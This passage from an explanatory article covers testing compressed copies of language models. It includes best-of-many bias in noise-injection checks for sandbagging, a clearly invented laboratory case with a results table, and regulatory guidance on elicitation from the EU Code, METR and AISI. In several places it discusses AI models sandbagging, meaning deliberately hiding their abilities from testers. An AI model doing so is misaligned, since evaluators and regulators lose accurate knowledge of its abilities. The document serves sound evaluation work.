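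Adding more copies makes the bias worse. Tice and colleagues took the noise level that had worked best for each of three models, drew 100 new noise patterns at that level, and found that the best score kept rising with the number of patterns. Some of the gains were probably real, but the best score can only rise or stay level as copies are added, even if the noise reveals no hidden ability.

As with LASER's settings, the tester can correct for this bias by choosing the best copy on one set of questions and testing it on another. If the copy's 65% was luck, its expected score on the second set is 50%. The copy must keep exactly the same noise pattern, because new random numbers at the same noise level would create a different model. The second set also has to be large enough, because a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points on 100 questions and 2.5 points on 400. Choosing the best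 of 20 prompts or the best of several repairs creates the same bias, so it also requires a second set of questions.

### An invented case

In this invented example, a laboratory trains a 16-bit model on its private manual of 600 recipes for chemical solutions, then makes a 4-bit copy to run on a laptop. Each test question asks how many grams of a substance a recipe needs for a given volume, so the model must recall a concentration and do a calculation. The testers use 400 recipes for the test and reserve the other 200 for choosing settings and for repair. They use the original model, from before it was trained on the manual, as the model never taught the material.

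The 4-bit copy misses 100 answers that the original gets right. Each row from sampling to repair covers only the answers that the earlier ones did not recover.

| Step | Result for the 4-bit copy | Control | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the conditions | 4.6 bits per weight, greedy decoding, 1,000 tokens | A second run of the original loses 4 answers and gains 4 | The software causes few flips |
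| Same questions | 200 of 400 right; the original gets 280. The copy loses 100 answers and gains 20 | The untaught model gets 8 of 400 | The loss is real |
| Four options | Right on 76 of the 100 missing answers | Guessing gives 25. The original is right on 54 of its 120 failures (45%) | Many answers remain recognisable |
| 20 samples | 34 of the 100 are right at least 5 times | The original manages 18 of its 120 failures (15%) | Some answers are demoted |
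| Higher token limit | At 4,000 tokens, 26 of the other 66 are right; at 8,000, 27 | The original gets 5 of its other 102 failures (5%) | Some answers were cut short |
| Repair on the 200 spare recipes | 17 of the other 39 are right | The untaught model gets 12 of 400 after the same training (3%) | Some recipes survived in the weights |
| Precision sweep | 69% at 8 bits, 50% at 4 and 11% at 3 | The original scores 70% | Less precision never helps |
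| 100 noisy copies | The best scores 55% on the spare recipes and 49% on the test | A benign model also rises from 50% to 55% on the spare recipes | No sign of suppression |

Sampling, more tokens and repair recovered 78 of the 100 missing answers (34 + 27 + 17). If these answers had behaved like the controls, the same steps would have recovered about 19 (15 + 3 + 1). The difference is 59, with a 95% interval of roughly 48 to 70, so the testers can conclude that at least about half of the missing answers were still available in some form. The other 22 may be lost, or may need a better repair.

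The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were in the test. It would be too narrow if the original model's failures were a poor control, for instance because they involve longer calculations. The split between demoted and cut-short answers is also rough, because allowing longer answers would probably have fixed some of the 34 that sampling recovered.

The 20 questions that only the copy got right could mean that compression revealed an ability the original did not show. To check, the testers reword those questions and ask both models again. The copy gets 9 right and the original gets 7, so the copy's gains look like ordinary flips.

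The noise sweep took 40,000 answers on the spare recipes, half of them from the benign model, while sampling took 4,400. The laboratory could reasonably have skipped the sweep because it had trained the model itself and had no reason to suspect sandbagging, but a regulator testing a model from a developer it doesn't know could not reasonably skip it.

### Which version to test

When a developer has many versions of a model, the right one to test depends on the claim being tested. To estimate the most that a model could do, the tester should usually use full precision, a large compute budget and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. For example, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. To learn what users will experience, the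 tester needs the version that users receive.

Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that developers often evaluate a model at full precision and then release a compressed copy based on that result. He wants evaluations and certificates to state the precision and configuration of the model tested. This would take almost no extra work, and it would let buyers see whether a certificate covers the copy being sold.

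The article wrongly reports that precision labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, an error that shows why the measurement matters. In the QuantiBias measurements, the labels overstated compression, because the files had 11 to 40% more bits per weight than the labels suggested. The factor of 3 to 14 matches how much smaller the compressed models were than the 16-bit originals.

QuantiBias includes 320 open-ended requests in eight languages that test for stereotypes. In one, a landlord asks for advice about students and middle-aged tenants who are behind on rent. Quantized copies of Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in about 97% of multiple-choice questions, but an independent AI judge found a stereotype in roughly a quarter of their open-ended answers. A certificate based only on the refusal and multiple-choice tests would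 have missed this.

The results don't show that compression caused the stereotypes. Under the independent judge, the rate was 23.8% at 4 bits and 26.6% at about 1 bit, and with 320 requests a difference that small could easily be chance. A smaller judge from the same family as the tested model found far fewer stereotypes but a steeper rise, from 4.2% to 7.8%. Ferrara therefore treats the increase with compression as provisional. The article still concludes that a model can pass every test and "reach users measurably more biased", which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The results do support testing open-ended answers in several languages and with more than one judge.

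A test at full precision often gives a reasonable upper limit on ability, because compression usually lowers scores. It is a poor guide to refusals, stereotypes or knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. A developer that has used unlearning on a model and plans to publish its weights should first test 8-bit and 4-bit copies, since anyone can make them after release.

Outside providers are harder to test because a company that hosts a published model can choose its own precision, and the model's name may not indicate which. Knowing the weight file isn't enough either, because, as Ferrara points out, the serving software can determine whether the multiplications run at 16 or 4 bits. A tester with the published weights can run a fixed set of questions locally and compare the answers with the provider's. If two local runs agree on 98% of answers but the provider's agree with them on only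 88%, the provider's setup differs in some way, which might be the precision, a hidden instruction or another decoding rule. The provider can also change its setup at any time, so the report should give the provider's name and the date, and the tester should repeat the fixed set later.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has the most detailed official requirements. It applies to general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, such as helping with large cyberattacks. Developers can choose to follow it or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

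Developers who sign the Code commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging, for instance by adjusting compute, tools and prompts or by training the model further. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve, and the test setup must match how people are expected to use the model. Evaluators should get enough compute for long runs and reruns and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

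The Code doesn't set a number of samples, a token budget or a precision. Its definition of a model covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and the widely used ones. A widely used 4-bit copy seems to qualify, although the Code's examples concern fine-tuning, tools and safety measures.

Another provision could let a compressed copy avoid scrutiny. A developer does not have to appoint outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and a compressed copy will usually meet it because compression lowered its scores. The other conditions should prevent abuse, because the developer must also have no reason to foresee a material increase in risk. For a model that has been through unlearning, the experiments with 4-bit rounding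 provide such a reason.

METR's (2024) more practical guidance divides failures into three kinds. Some are spurious and easy to fix, such as a reply in a format that the marking software can't read. The tester should fix these even during the final test, or count the runs as successes. Others are real limitations with no obvious fix. The tester should try to overcome these on separate development tasks, but count any that remain as failures in the final score. The third kind has an easy fix that might cause failures elsewhere. For example, telling a model always to answer in grams would help with the salt question but make it get a question that asks for moles wrong.

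Testers have to decide whether each failure is real or spurious. METR's *autonomy evals guide*, an early draft (version 0.1), says the result will be too high if testers wrongly treat real failures as spurious, and too low if they miss failures that are easy to fix. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do this work within a month, which is close to the Code's 20 business days.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist for the institute's researchers. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the tuning data, and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. Reporting the failures helps readers account for best-of-many bias. If readers know that the researchers tried 20 prompts, they can judge how much of the best prompt's score may be due to luck.

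None of these three documents specifically asks testers to compare a compressed model with its original on the same questions.

### Reporting a curve

One objection to requiring testers to find everything a model could do is that the search has no natural end, because they can always add another prompt, another repair or another million tokens. Another is that exhaustive testing overstates practical risk, because few people will ever use an ability that appears only after a month of expert work and 100 attempts per question. METR shares some of this concern and presents its example protocol as an attempt to avoid being overly conservative.

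Both objections apply mainly to reporting a single best score. A tester can instead report scores at several levels of effort and what each level required. In the invented case, the 4-bit copy might score 50% with one short answer per question, 60% with 8,000 tokens, and 67% with 8,000 tokens after a repair. The first figure is useful to someone choosing a laptop assistant, while the last is more useful to someone worried about a rival who steals the file and knows how to train it. The original might score 70% with short answers and 72% with 8,000 tokens, so the scores would also show that extra effort closes much of the gap between the two models.

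The AI Security Institute also recommends considering who might make the effort, since malicious users differ in skill, expertise and computing power. They also differ in how easily they can pick out a right answer. A hacker can check whether an attack works, but someone following instructions for a chemical synthesis might not learn that the instructions are wrong until the synthesis fails. The curve should therefore show both pass@k and the score after choosing among the samples in a realistic way.

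Developers already publish some of this information. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists practices that developers reported, including flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and pass@5 results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A pass@5 figure is one point on the curve. Adding pass@1 and pass@25 would show whether the score was still rising, and would require 20 more samples per question.

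The slope of the curve where testing stops is part of the result. If the last doubling of effort added 6 points, the true limit is probably well above the final score. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, notes that the EU Code asks developers to add safety margins for uncertainty in their risk assessments. The margin should be larger if the curve is still rising than if it has levelled off.
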